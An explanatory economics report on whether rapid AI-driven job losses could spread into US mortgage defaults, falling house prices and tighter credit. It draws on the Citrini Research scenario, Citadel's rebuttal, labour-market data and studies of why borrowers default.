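# How rapid AI-driven unemployment could spread through mortgage and collateral markets

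## The claimed chain from AI layoffs to a mortgage crisis

Most Americans who buy a home borrow most of the price and repay it from their wages, often over 30 years, with the home as collateral. Lenders therefore depend on those wages. Since early 2026, investors and economists have argued over what would happen if artificial intelligence (AI) took over a large amount of well-paid office work within a few years. They disagree about whether missed mortgage payments by displaced workers, meaning people who lose a job or much of its pay because AI does the work, could cause a wider fall in house prices and a shortage of credit. This had not happened by December 2026, when US unemployment was near 4%, so every answer is conditional.

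Citrini Research, a small investment research firm, brought the question to a wide public with *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis* (2026), an essay published on 22 February and written as a memo from June 2028. Share prices dipped that week, and Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) attributed part of the dip to the essay.

### What the scenario claims

Citrini Research's scenario is set in June 2028, with unemployment at 10.2% and the S&P 500 share index 38% below its peak. Companies have replaced office workers with AI agents, the displaced workers spend less, and companies that sell to them respond to thinner profits by buying more AI and cutting more staff. One product manager in the scenario earned $180,000 a year, searched for work for six months and now makes $45,000 driving for Uber. House values in the scenario have dropped over the past year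 by 11% in San Francisco, 9% in Seattle and 8% in Austin. Early missed payments are rising in neighbourhoods where borrowers have credit scores of 780 or more, out of a maximum of 850.

These borrowers made down payments of 20%, and their lenders checked their incomes. The loans behind the 2008 crisis were bad from the start, but the central claim here is that "in 2028, the loans were good on day one" and the borrowers lost earning power afterwards. If that can happen, choosing borrowers carefully protects a lender less than it seems to.

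Citrini Research calls the piece "a scenario, not a prediction" and expects some of it never to come true. Retellings tend to omit that, even within the story, "we are not yet in a full-blown mortgage crisis." Missed payments remain well below their 2008 level, and the mortgage market cracks in the second half of 2028 only if the narrator's fears prove right. The financial damage that has already occurred in the story is mostly in private loans to software companies and in the life insurers that hold them.

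Citrini Research attributes every earlier American mortgage crisis to reckless lending, a jump in interest rates or the collapse of one industry in one region, such as oil in Texas in the 1980s, and argues that none of these fits 2028. This step looks weak, because San Francisco, Seattle and Austin losing technology jobs together would look much like the Texan case, repeated in several cities at once. That makes the history of regional slumps more useful as evidence than Citrini Research suggests.

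### Citadel Securities' reply

Two days later the trading firm Citadel Securities published *The 2026 Global Intelligence Crisis*, a rebuttal by its strategist Frank Flight that disputed the beginning of the chain (Flight, 2026). Survey data on daily use of AI at work looked "unexpectedly stable", and job advertisements for software engineers were up 11% from a year earlier. Flight argued that new technologies spread slowly, then quickly, then slowly again as the easy uses run out. He also argued that replacing large numbers of office workers would take far more computing power than companies now use, and that the extra demand would raise its price, perhaps until people were cheaper for some tasks.

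Flight also disputed that spending would collapse. If output rises, national accounting implies that households, investing firms, the government or foreigners are buying it. Owners spend their profits, invest them or pay tax on them. A democratic government facing mass displacement of workers would probably step in. Flight concluded that AI could cause a lasting slump in demand only if adoption accelerated, machines replaced nearly all labour, computing power grew without limit, investment absorbed almost none of the gains, and the government did nothing.

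This is a serious objection to the first link, the loss of income, and to the idea that layoffs must feed on themselves. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay*, treated the rebuttal as close to decisive, and for the economy as a whole it may be. But Flight does not discuss mortgages or house prices, and he could be right about demand while the mortgage question stays open, because the accounting point concerns totals. A chip maker's profits can keep national spending up without paying a laid-off programmer's mortgage. A mortgage crisis also would not require machines to replace nearly all labour. In the Great Recession, the share of mortgage balances that became seriously delinquent in a year peaked somewhere above 8%.

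Lichtenberg also reported a middle case, which the analyst Paul Kedrosky had put to the *Financial Times*: a repeat of "Engels' pause". The economist Robert Allen gave that name to a period in the late 18th and early 19th centuries when Britain's output per head grew while wages stagnated. A repeat would be unpleasant for workers but would probably have only a mild effect on mortgages, because most American borrowers owe a fixed monthly sum that a stagnant wage still covers. The claimed chain depends on mortgage holders' pay falling.

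### How a mortgage works

Suppose a couple buys a house for $600,000, paying $120,000 from savings and borrowing $480,000. The house is the collateral, meaning the lender may take it if the couple does not repay the loan. The loan-to-value ratio (LTV) is the loan balance divided by the current value of the house, here 480,000 / 600,000, or 80%. The couple's home equity is the value of the house minus the loan balance, or $120,000.

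Both figures move with the market even if the couple does nothing. After an 11% fall, the scenario's figure for San Francisco, the house is worth $534,000, the LTV is 90% and the equity is $54,000. At a value of $450,000 the couple would have negative equity of $30,000: a sale would not raise enough to clear the debt. Americans call such a loan "underwater". (The small part of the loan that the couple repays in its first years makes little difference to this arithmetic.)

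A borrower who is behind on payments, usually by 30 days or more, is delinquent. Most delinquent borrowers catch up. Default is more serious. It usually means payments are at least 90 days late, and it can lead to foreclosure, the legal process by which the lender takes and sells the house. The borrower keeps any money left after the debt and costs are paid, but if the sale doesn't cover them, someone on the lending side takes a loss.

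Lenders sort borrowers by how likely they are to repay. Prime borrowers have good credit records and steady, documented incomes. Subprime borrowers, who were at the centre of the 2008 crisis, have weak credit records or shaky finances, and often make small down payments. Very few new loans are subprime now. McBride (2026), in *Q3 NY Fed Report*, an instalment of the housing newsletter CalculatedRisk, noted that a large majority of recent loans went to borrowers with credit scores above 760 and almost none to borrowers below 620. Citrini Research's borrowers with scores of 780 are therefore fairly ordinary recent buyers.

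It also matters who guarantees the loan. The credit risk on an agency mortgage is guaranteed by Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac, which are government-backed companies, or by a federal programme, so investors who hold the loan get their money even if the couple stops paying. The programmes include those of the Federal Housing Administration (FHA), which serves many buyers with little saved, and the Department of Veterans Affairs. Other mortgages have no such guarantee, including "jumbo" loans, which are too large for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac to buy and are common in the expensive cities highlighted in the scenario.

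Americans owed $13.4 trillion on mortgages in the third quarter of 2026, about 70% of all household debt, according to Federal Reserve Bank of New York figures reported by Derby (2026) in *NY Fed finds troubled debt levels ticked up in third quarter*. The bank described the flow of mortgages into serious delinquency as low by historical standards, but conditions have slowly worsened. In the same quarter, 4.42% of home loans were delinquent, 0.43 percentage points more than a year earlier, and lenders began foreclosure on 0.21%, according to Mortgage Bankers Association figures reported by McBride (2026) in *MBA*. The foreclosure rate on FHA loans was 1.89%, the highest since early 2017. The strain is mostly among borrowers with less money, who are a different group from the one in the scenario.

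### From lost pay to tighter credit

If the couple's $480,000 loan has a fixed interest rate of 6% over 30 years, the monthly payment is about $2,880 before property tax and insurance. For a household living on one salary of $180,000, that is 19% of income before tax. If the salary drops to $45,000, like that of the product manager turned driver, the same payment takes 77%, which makes the loan more or less unpayable out of earnings.

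Layoffs may not lead to missed mortgage payments right away. In the scenario, high earners live on their savings for two or three quarters, then use credit cards, draw on retirement accounts and borrow against their homes to keep their mortgages current. Greg Willett, an economist at the rental insurance firm LeaseLock, told reporters for an article carried by WTOP that most people let card and car payments lapse before they miss a mortgage payment. The delay gives people time to find work, but mortgage data would also look healthy for a good while after they lost their incomes.

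When the money runs out, the couple can sell, reach an agreement with the lender or wait for foreclosure. A sale is forced if the owner cannot postpone it, whether because a court has ordered it or because the owner has run out of money. Lenders have more flexibility in these cases than they once had. Michael Merritt, who runs the default department at BOK Financial, pointed in the same article to the relief lenders gave after 2008 and in 2020, and to the "graceful exit" they can arrange for owners who cannot stay.

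Forced sales then lower prices if they come faster than willing buyers do. The size of the effect is uncertain, and at first so is its direction, because frightened owners who still have jobs may stay put and keep their houses off the market, as Willett thought possible. Lower prices also bring in buyers who could not afford the area before. Citrini Research counters that the marginal buyer, whose offer sets the price, works in the same industries as the seller and has the same worries about pay. That is plausible in San Francisco but much less so in a city with a mixed economy.

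Lower house prices affect mortgage lenders and investors in two ways. First, if a foreclosed house sells for less than the debt, whoever bears the credit risk takes a loss. Second, investors hold many mortgages as mortgage-backed securities (MBS), which are bonds funded by the payments on a pool of home loans. Some investors buy these bonds with borrowed money. If the bonds lose value, those investors' lenders may ask for cash, and the investors may have to sell bonds to raise it. A fire sale is forced selling that pushes a price below what unhurried buyers would normally pay, and it can happen with bonds as well as houses.

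Lenders that have lost money, or fear that they will, tighten credit. A bank that wanted 20% down on the $600,000 house might ask for 25%, so the next buyer would need $150,000 in savings instead of $120,000. Nelya Calev, a property broker near Seattle, thought lenders might require larger down payments from people in exposed occupations, but Jeffrey Taylor of the mortgage services firm Mphasis Digital Risk doubted that a spike in unemployment would change how lenders weigh debts against income. If credit does tighten, fewer people can bid and prices fall again, which adds to lenders' losses and restarts the chain.

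### A common shock or a cascade

Many people could default without any such loop. If one employer lays off a thousand homeowners and a hundred of them stop paying their mortgages, the layoffs are a common cause of those defaults, and none of the defaults need have caused another. In a default cascade, earlier defaults cause later ones by lowering prices or making credit harder to get. A household's default is part of a cascade if it would not have happened without the earlier defaults.

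Suppose the couple's neighbour has an identical house and loan, loses her job and wants to sell. With prices down 11%, she gets $534,000, pays selling costs of, say, 6%, repays the $480,000 debt and keeps about $22,000. If a run of foreclosures on the street cuts the price to $500,000 before she sells, she has $470,000 after costs, which is $10,000 less than she owes, and she may well default unless she can find the difference. That default would be part of the cascade rather than the common shock that took her job, because without the foreclosures she would have sold and repaid the loan. On these assumptions, a sale no longer covers the debt once prices have fallen by about 15%, which is more than the scenario has in any city by June 2028. By its own figures, the scenario describes a common shock that has not yet turned into a cascade, at least for buyers who put 20% down.

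Suppose each fall in prices forces enough further sales to cause another fall a fraction *f* as large. The total fall is then the first one multiplied by 1/(1 − *f*), which is called the feedback multiplier. A first fall of 4% becomes a total of 5% if *f* is 0.2 and 8% if *f* is 0.5. The process ends on its own unless *f* reaches 1. Citrini Research describes a loop "with no natural brake" but doesn't estimate *f* for houses or anything else. Most of the disagreement about a mortgage crisis is about the size of *f*.

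Present-day data provide only a hint that lost income matters more than lost equity. The New York Fed's *Where Are Mortgage Delinquencies Rising the Most?* (Liberty Street Economics, 2026) sorts counties by how much unemployment had changed over a year. The rate at which mortgages became seriously delinquent rose by nearly 0.6 percentage points where unemployment had risen most, and by about 0.2 points where it had held steady or fallen. Delinquency also rose where house prices were falling, but that relationship was weaker. These are correlations from a calm year, in which about 1.3% of balances became seriously delinquent, and weak job markets and weak house prices can share a cause. The richest quarter of neighbourhoods, where the trouble occurs in the scenario, had hardly been affected.

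McBride (2026), in *Q3 Update*, rules out a surge of foreclosures that could drag house prices down in this cycle, because lending has been sound and most owners have substantial equity. Citrini Research agrees that lending has been sound but argues that this might not be enough to prevent a crisis. Equity is the stronger objection to Citrini's argument, because an owner who can sell at a profit has little reason to let the lender take the house. But equity is unevenly distributed. *Record home equity masks troubling rise in underwater loans* (Lee, 2026) reported in August that total home equity and the number of owners with negative equity were both growing.

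## How fast AI could cut household incomes, and whose

Five million layoffs could raise the unemployment rate sharply or barely change it, depending on how quickly they happen and how quickly people find other work. Any claim about AI and mortgages should therefore include how fast jobs are lost as well as how many.

### Layoffs, job-finding and the number out of work

Suppose AI displaces 5 million American workers, and employers lay them off in equal monthly batches. Suppose also that a fixed share *h* of those still out of work find a job each month. This share is the job-finding rate. If the layoffs take *T* months, the number still out of work at the end is

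(5 million / *T*) × (1 − (1 − *h*)ᵀ) / *h*

Here 5 million / *T* is the number of people in each monthly batch of layoffs. The rest of the formula gives the number of batches' worth of people still out of work: all of the latest batch, a share 1 − *h* of the one before, (1 − *h*)² of the one before that, and so on. With layoffs over one year and a job-finding rate of 15%, each batch is about 417,000 people and 5.7 batches' worth are still out of work, or about 2.4 million people. If the same layoffs take five years, each batch is about 83,000 people, and the backlog levels off at 6.7 batches' worth, or about 0.56 million.

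The American labour force is about 172 million people, so every 1.72 million extra unemployed add one percentage point to the unemployment rate.

| Monthly job-finding rate | Still out of work if the layoffs take one year | Still out of work if they take five years |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.6 million (0.9 points) | 0.33 million (0.2 points) |
| 15% | 2.4 million (1.4 points) | 0.56 million (0.3 points) |
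| 5% | 3.8 million (2.2 points) | 1.6 million (0.9 points) |

If 15% of unemployed people find work each month, 1.9 million of the 5 million who lose their jobs (38%) will still be looking six months after being laid off. If only 5% find work each month, 3.7 million will still be looking. These totals are the same whether the layoffs take one year or five. But spreading the layoffs out means fewer households are in trouble in the same month, so fewer try to sell houses to the same buyers.

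The formula holds the job-finding rate fixed, which makes fast layoffs look less damaging than they would be. People tend to find jobs more slowly when they have been out of work for a long time or when many applicants compete for the same openings. Five million layoffs would probably lower the rate if they happened within a year, but might not if they were spread over five. A fairer comparison could use a job-finding rate of 25% for slow layoffs and 5% for fast ones, which makes the gap more than elevenfold.

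The San Francisco Fed's *Job-Finding Anomalies of the Current Expansion* (2026) puts the usual job-finding rate for unemployed Americans at 25% to 30%. The rate was 25% in January 2026, down from 30% three years before. Between December 2006 and December 2009 it fell by about 13 percentage points, or 45%, which implies a low of about 16%. The 15% row is therefore realistic for the unemployed as a whole in a very bad recession. The 5% row is far worse, and is perhaps better read as the rate for specialists whose whole occupation is shrinking.

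*White-collar opportunities drive job openings* (Irwin, 2026) reports, from Labor Department data, that employers laid off or discharged 1% of their workers in October 2026, a rate near its historic low. That is around 1.6 million people. The fast version of the example adds about a quarter to this monthly total. The slow version adds about 5%, which would be hard to distinguish from normal monthly variation.

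### The labour market in late 2026

The latest US figures don't look like the start of a wave of job losses. Unemployment fell to 4.0% in November, although employers cut 6,000 jobs when analysts had expected a gain of around 90,000 (Rainey, 2026, *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*). Rainey attributed the drop in unemployment to people leaving the labour force, which shrank by 178,000 in the month and by 1 million over the year. Hourly wages rose 3% over 12 months, while prices rose 3.7%.

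A shrinking labour force would matter because displaced workers who give up looking lose income without counting as unemployed. But the 1 million figure is probably an artefact. The Bureau of Labor Statistics updates its population estimates each January without revising earlier months, so comparisons across that date use different baselines, as the economist Guy Berger explained in *BLS Jobs Report Recap (November)* (2026). An experimental bureau series that corrects for this shows the labour force growing by 337,000 over the year. Berger also noted that 80.7% of people of prime working age had jobs in November, unchanged from October. If displaced professionals in their forties were giving up in large numbers, that share should be falling.

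In August, 5.7 million people wanted work but were not counted as unemployed, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026). That number had changed little from July.

Unemployment rose by roughly a percentage point between early 2023 and early 2026. The Chicago Fed's *A Closer Look at the “Low-Hire, Low-Fire” Labor Market* (2026) attributes almost 80% of the rise to a lower job-finding rate and only 20% to more people losing or leaving jobs. According to the San Francisco Fed, the job-finding rate fell by 30% in three years among unemployed people with college degrees but rose among those who had not finished high school. In 2006–09, by contrast, the rate fell at every level of education. If graduates started near the average rate of 30%, their rate is now about 21%, and another 30% fall would take it to the 15% in the table.

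The economists at the San Francisco Fed listed early displacement by AI as one possible reason for slow hiring, along with cuts at technology companies and government contractors and reductions in the number of managers. Their data cannot separate these causes, but a laid-off professional with a mortgage faces the same problem whichever is responsible. Hiring Lab (2026), the research arm of the job site Indeed, warned in June that the lack of hiring "leaves no cushion to reabsorb workers who lose their jobs", so unemployment could rise quickly if demand weakened.

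The job market may be improving slightly. *JOLTS Preview (October)* (Berger 2026) reports that hiring over the first ten months of 2026 was 1.7% above its level in late 2025 and layoffs were 2.3% lower. Job openings in October rose by 162,000 in finance and insurance and by 108,000 in professional and business services, the kind of work that seems most exposed to AI, as Irwin pointed out. One month of openings is weak evidence, but in a scenario of rapid AI-driven unemployment, openings in these industries would be falling.

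Layoffs that employers blame on AI are rising from a low base. *Challenger Report* (Blumenfeld, 2026), a monthly count by the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas, recorded 692,510 announced job cuts from January to November 2026, 41% fewer than a year earlier. Employers cited AI for 142,393 of them, or 21%, according to the firm's figures in *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (CFi.CN, 2026), a Chinese financial news item. The cuts attributed to AI averaged about 13,000 a month, compared with 417,000 in the fast version of the example.

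The count could be too high or too low. Some companies may cite AI because it sounds better to investors than weak sales, and others may cut jobs because of AI without saying so. Many announcements also describe plans that take years. Procter & Gamble, for example, said in November that it would shrink its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030, a timeline much closer to the five-year column than the one-year column.

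### What studies of exposed occupations have found

AI exposure is the share of a job's tasks that AI could do or speed up. Researchers usually score occupations by exposure and compare the highest-scoring with the lowest. *On-the-Job Exposure to AI Among Lower-Income Workers* (Kneebone and Holmes, 2025) ranks occupations by how much they depend on tasks such as processing information and scheduling, and classifies the top quarter as highly exposed. These occupations employed 30.6 million Americans in 2023, or about 17% of everyone with earnings. AI could displace these workers, but it could also make them more productive and better paid.

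The best-known evidence of harm comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025), which used monthly payroll data from ADP, the largest American payroll software provider. After adjusting for shocks that hit whole firms, the economists found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI had fallen by 16% relative to their peers in less exposed ones. Experienced workers had seen no such fall. In the August 2026 revision, with data to June, the gap for young workers had widened to 19%, and there was still no comparable gap for experienced workers. The economists found no evidence of job displacement across the whole economy.

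They traced the gap mainly to employers hiring fewer young people and little to layoffs, and found that base pay had hardly adjusted. They also caution that the gap shrinks when they control for education, that some of the trends began before generative AI, and that the pattern is stronger in their ADP sample than in national surveys. They call the results descriptive and do not claim to have measured what AI caused.

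Other data point in the same direction but suggest a smaller effect. In *Young Workers’ Employment Drops in Occupations with High AI Exposure*, a Dallas Fed study, Atkinson and Yamco (2026) found that employment fell with exposure only among younger workers, mainly because fewer people moved directly into exposed jobs from outside the workforce, as new graduates do. Layoffs contributed little, and they inferred only a slight effect on national unemployment. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, reports that among new graduates with the most exposed degrees, initial employment was 5 percentage points lower and earnings were 13% lower, partly because they went into worse-paid industries.

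Denmark has better data, since its official statistics record which firms use AI and its registers record every wage payment. *AI Adoption and Firm Size* (Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler, 2026) compares employment at firms that first used AI in 2023 with the path it had been on. By late 2025, these firms had fallen 11% further behind their earlier paths than other firms had. The shortfall was 25% in exposed occupations and 7% in others. All of it came from firms with fewer than 100 full-time-equivalent workers, again through less hiring, and wages did not respond. These firms are too small a part of the economy to move total employment, but an 11% shortfall in under three years is not trivial, and it would matter much more if large firms followed.

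Several studies find little or no evidence that AI has reduced jobs or pay. *Rethinking Automation Risk* (2026), a Chicago Fed working paper, found that occupations where AI is most applicable gained both jobs and pay between 2019 and 2024, though its data end too early to show much about the newest systems. An October 2026 analysis by the Yale Budget Lab, a policy research centre, found no clear link between AI use and employment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026).

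The largest estimate in circulation, that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have if the 2005–19 trend had continued, is also the least reliable. It comes from the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, a policy group. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) quotes their explanation: "The missing workers aren't being laid off." White-collar employment has actually fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023. The rest of the 1.5 million depends on the assumption that the old trend would have continued, and the researchers mention higher interest rates and the pandemic hiring spree as other possible causes.

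The studies conflict on pay. *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026), written for the asset manager Apollo, compared 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025, based on records of how people use Anthropic's AI, Claude. It found no effect on employment, but real wage growth in the most exposed occupations was 6.7% lower after 2023. It put the loss at $28 billion a year across 5.8 million workers, or roughly $4,800 each. The payroll studies from the United States and Denmark, by contrast, found that employment adjusted while pay held steady. Those studies deserve more weight because they follow individual workers or firms, not averages for whole occupations, which shift whenever the mix of workers changes. Edlich and Slok found no significant effect on top earners, and the loss fell mostly on the lowest-paid, who are less likely to own a home.

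These changes affect lenders differently. A layoff stops the income that pays an existing mortgage. Slower hiring mostly hurts people who have no mortgage yet, and it affects lenders later, by reducing the number of first-time buyers and lengthening job searches for anyone who is laid off. Pay that merely lags behind prices does little harm to a fixed-rate mortgage. Early retirement removes a salary without adding to unemployment, though older owners have often paid off much of their debt. So far, nearly all the evidence of harm from AI concerns hiring. In the formula, *h* has already fallen for graduates, and the monthly batch of layoffs is still small.

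### Forecasts of displacement

In May 2025 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, said AI could eliminate about half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years. This is the most quoted high forecast, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite it. In the same round of interviews, Amodei said unemployment could reach 10% to 20% in one to five years. Losing entry-level jobs would threaten fewer mortgages than the first forecast might suggest, because few people in those jobs have one. But unemployment of 10% or more would have to include many mid-career workers.

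*How Will AI Affect the Global Workforce?* (Goldman Sachs, 2025) gives a much lower estimate: widespread adoption of AI would displace 6% to 7% of American workers and raise unemployment by about half a percentage point during the transition, assuming that takes around ten years. The formula gives roughly the same result. Displacing 6.5% of the labour force, or 11 million people, over ten years leaves about 0.6 million out of work at a 15% job-finding rate, which adds 0.4 points to unemployment. But the small rise depends on the assumed ten years. If the same 11 million lost their jobs within two years, unemployment would rise by 1.8 points at a 15% job-finding rate and by 3.8 points at 5%.

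British estimates are wider still, from zero to about 8 million jobs lost "over the long run", according to *Generative AI* by the Bank of England economist Edward Egan. Eight million is roughly a quarter of all jobs in Britain. Egan noted that most analysts expect new roles and higher productivity to offset much of the loss, and that surveys of British firms so far show little effect. But job advertisements in the most exposed occupations have fallen by almost 40% since mid-2022, more than twice the fall in the least exposed, although Egan warned that these occupations may be more sensitive to a weak economy. A total for "the long run" is of little use for the mortgage question, because it could describe either column of the table.

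Citrini Research's scenario has unemployment reaching 10.2% in June 2028. Starting from 4.0% in November 2026, about 10.7 million more people would be out of work within 19 months. If 15% of unemployed people found work each month, employers would have to lay off an extra 1.7 million people a month, roughly doubling the present number of layoffs. The extra layoffs would total 32 million, more than the whole highly exposed workforce that Kneebone and Holmes counted. If only 5% found work each month, it would take about 860,000 extra layoffs a month, or 16 million in all. The scenario is still possible, because some people would lose two jobs and falling demand would eliminate some jobs that AI cannot do. But for unemployment to reach 10.2% by mid-2028, job-finding would probably have to collapse as well as layoffs surge.

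### Which workers have mortgages

Age matters most here, and for now it makes the scenario less likely, because the 22- to 25-year-olds in the payroll study show the clearest evidence of lost work and have the least mortgage debt. Census Bureau surveys show that a little over a third of American households headed by someone under 35 own their home, compared with about 60% of those headed by someone aged 35 to 44 and about 70% of those headed by someone aged 45 to 54. The share is much lower among 22- to 25-year-olds, many of whom do not head a household.

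The number of mortgaged homes affected depends heavily on which workers lose their jobs. About 50 million American homes carry a mortgage. If 60% of the 2.4 million people still out of work after a year of fast layoffs lived in a mortgaged home, as might be true of mid-career professionals, about 1.4 million homes would be affected, or just under 3%. If most of them were recent graduates and the share was 10%, the figure would be 240,000 homes, or 0.5%. These shares are rough assumptions, and the totals include the many households that would keep paying from savings or a partner's wage.

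Only 20% of workers highly exposed to AI live in lower-income households, which Kneebone and Holmes define as those with less than 80% of the median income in their area. The rest, about 24 million, live in better-off households, where homeownership is more common. But exposed workers include at least two groups with little in common financially.

Clerical workers are the larger of these two groups. About a third of highly exposed workers have office and administrative jobs, for example as secretaries, receptionists or office clerks. Among exposed workers in lower-income households, the share is half. These figures imply that around 7 million of the 10 million exposed clerical workers live in households above the lower-income line. Because clerical pay is modest, most of those households must have another earner. Losing the clerical wage would hurt, but the other income would still cover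 part of the mortgage. The other 3 million workers have less to fall back on, and those who own homes are more likely to have small down payments and FHA loans, where foreclosures are already highest.

The pressure on clerical work may also affect men and women unequally. *Men Are Experiencing More Job Growth Than Women in AI-Exposed Occupations* (Smith 2026, Pew Research Center) found that workers without a bachelor's degree account for most of the gap in job growth. Most secretaries are women without degrees, so this finding is consistent with AI or other office software already reducing secretarial jobs, though it could have other explanations.

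Highly paid professionals, such as software developers, lawyers and financial analysts, usually have more savings, more home equity and better credit records than lower-paid workers. But they also have bigger loans, including jumbo loans that no government programme guarantees, and a salary of $180,000 is hard to replace. Two professionals in the same household may well work in the same industry, in which case both could lose their jobs at once. The scenario depends on this group losing income, but the studies have so far found the least harm among them.

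Geography adds to the difference. Technology companies account for 26% of the job cuts announced in 2026, and California for 20%, according to Blumenfeld, although California has only about a ninth of the country's jobs. In November, however, Ohio, where Procter & Gamble has its headquarters, had the most announced cuts of any state, and insurers announced 5,711, their highest monthly total on record. If AI displacement spreads from software to insurance and back-office work, it will reach cities where houses are cheaper and loans are smaller, but where one or two employers may support much of the local housing market.

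### How much pay displaced workers lose

Laid-off workers can keep earning less long after they find new jobs. Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan (1993), in *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers*, followed Pennsylvania workers who had spent at least six years with an employer and then left during a mass layoff in the 1980s. Compared with the earnings of similar workers who kept their jobs, theirs began to slip before the layoff, fell sharply when it came, and then only partly recovered. Years later they still earned about 25% less. The losses were large even for people who found work at similar firms.

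A 25% loss of income would strain households, but most borrowers could still pay their mortgages. For the example household on $180,000, the mortgage payment would rise from 19% of income to 26%. Citrini's product manager lost 75%, three times the average long-run loss in Pennsylvania. The more common danger is a period with no salary, which lasts an average of 6.7 months at a monthly job-finding rate of 15% and 20 months at 5%.

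Workers laid off when unemployment is high also lose more earnings over the long run. Davis and von Wachter (2011), in *Recessions and the Costs of Job Loss*, used Social Security earnings records to follow men who had held steady jobs at larger firms. Those who lost their jobs in mass layoffs when national unemployment was below 6% lost the equivalent of 1.4 years of their previous earnings over the following two decades, with later losses discounted. Those laid off when unemployment was above 8% lost the equivalent of 2.8 years. Fast displacement would therefore put more people out of work at once and increase the lasting loss for each.

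Neither study was about AI, and most of the workers in them could still look for the same kind of job elsewhere. Braxton and Taska (2023), in *Technological Change and the Consequences of Job Loss*, studied a situation closer to displacement by AI. They measured how the skills listed in online job advertisements had changed by occupation, and estimated that technological change accounts for 45% of the earnings decline after job loss. Workers who lacked the skills newly required in their old occupation moved to lower-paid occupations where they could still use the skills they had. A displaced professional could end up in a much lower-paid job this way and, like a product manager driving for Uber, still count as employed in the official statistics.

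## Why borrowers who lose income miss mortgage payments

Most homeowners who lose a job keep paying their mortgage. The number who would default depends on why borrowers stop paying. Economists have three explanations, which differ on whether home equity keeps a borrower who has run out of cash from defaulting.

### Three explanations of default

According to the cash-flow explanation, people default because they lose a job, fall ill or get divorced and can no longer afford the payment. Home equity may not help in time, because selling a house takes months and banks are reluctant to lend to someone without an income.

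A strategic defaulter can afford the mortgage payments but stops making them because the debt is larger than the value of the house. On the view that defaults are strategic, negative equity causes them regardless of the borrower's income.

In the double-trigger explanation, borrowers default only when they can't make their payments and also owe more than the house is worth. Those who still have a job keep paying even if the loan is underwater, and those who lose a job but have equity sell the house and repay the lender.

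The table applies these explanations to the couple who owe $480,000 on a house they bought for $600,000.

| Explanation | No income or savings left, house worth $600,000 | Income intact, house worth $450,000 | No income or savings left, house worth $450,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash flow | Default | Keep paying | Default |
| Strategic | Sell and repay | Default | Default |
| Double trigger | Sell and repay | Keep paying | Default |

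Under all three explanations, a high earner with savings and equity keeps paying after a layoff. The predictions differ once the savings run out but the equity remains, as would happen to many displaced professionals. If the double trigger explanation is right, their layoffs lead to house sales, and defaults don't begin until prices have fallen a long way. If lack of cash is enough to cause default, defaults begin while prices are still high.

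Why borrowers default also affects how easily defaults could cascade. Falling house prices can cause strategic and double-trigger defaults, because both require negative equity. A cash-flow default would have happened at any house price, so it is part of the common shock to incomes rather than the cascade.

### Separating lack of cash from negative equity

Underwater borrowers default far more often than others. In 2011, when American house prices were at their lowest, the default rate in JPMorgan Chase's records was 8.7% for underwater borrowers and 1.2% for those who owed 80% or less of their home's value. Many economists took such gaps as a sign of strategic default, and estimates of the share of Great Recession defaults that were strategic ranged from 30% to 70%.

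For those estimates, researchers could measure a borrower's equity fairly well but rarely knew the borrower's income, so many used the local unemployment rate instead. That rate is a poor indicator of whether a particular borrower has lost a job, so studies that relied on it understated the effect of job loss and overstated the effect of negative equity.

In *Why Do Borrowers Default on Mortgages?*, Ganong and Noel (2023) used anonymised JPMorgan Chase records that linked 3.2 million mortgages to the borrowers' checking accounts between 2007 and 2015. They studied 139,212 defaults, which they defined as three missed payments.

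The method compares underwater defaulters with borrowers who defaulted while they still had equity. Negative equity cannot explain the second group's defaults, so something else must have gone wrong, and the drop in their incomes, measured from bank records, serves as a benchmark. If underwater defaulters lost just as much income, misfortune was necessary for their defaults too. Their defaults would look strategic if their incomes had moved no differently from those of other underwater borrowers.

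Ganong and Noel measured the change in monthly income over the year before default, as a percentage of the monthly mortgage payment. It fell by 92.8% of a payment for defaulters with equity, 87.1% for underwater defaulters and 0.9% for underwater borrowers in general. The share of underwater defaults that required some misfortune is therefore

(87.1 − 0.9) / (92.8 − 0.9) = 94%

At most 6% of the defaults studied were strategic, meaning that the borrower could afford the payments but chose to stop making them. The share stayed low in every year from 2008 to 2015 and was no higher in states where lenders cannot pursue a borrower's other assets. The share reached 11% to 13% among defaulters who owed more than twice what their house was worth, and 13% among those who missed three payments in a row instead of falling behind gradually.

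Ganong and Noel then estimated how many of the other 94% also needed negative equity. Places where house prices fall often lose jobs as well, which would distort a direct comparison, so they used the fact that house prices in some cities consistently swing more than in others when prices across the region move. They adjusted for each city's industries and its employment's sensitivity to the regional economy. By this method, negative equity raised the default rate by 43%, so 0.43 / 1.43, or 30%, of underwater defaults would not have happened without it. Subtracting the 6% that were strategic leaves 24% for the double trigger. The remaining 70% were cash-flow defaults, which would have happened even if the borrowers had had equity.

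The 6% figure is more reliable than the split between 24% and 70%. Ganong and Noel calculated that Gupta and Hansman's study of an unusual type of adjustable-rate loan implies that negative equity was necessary for 50% of underwater defaults among those borrowers. Ganong and Noel's own estimate for retirees, whose incomes depend less on local jobs, implies only 11% to 14%. "Misfortune" here means anything that makes a borrower with equity default, including illness and divorce, so the 70% does not measure job losses alone.

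These results suggest that if house prices in a city fell far enough to put every borrower underwater and nothing else changed, defaults would rise by something like 40%, whereas the raw gap of 2011 would suggest a sevenfold rise. On this estimate, falling prices do increase defaults, but much less than people feared in 2009. The estimate leaves out defaults by people who lost their jobs because prices fell.

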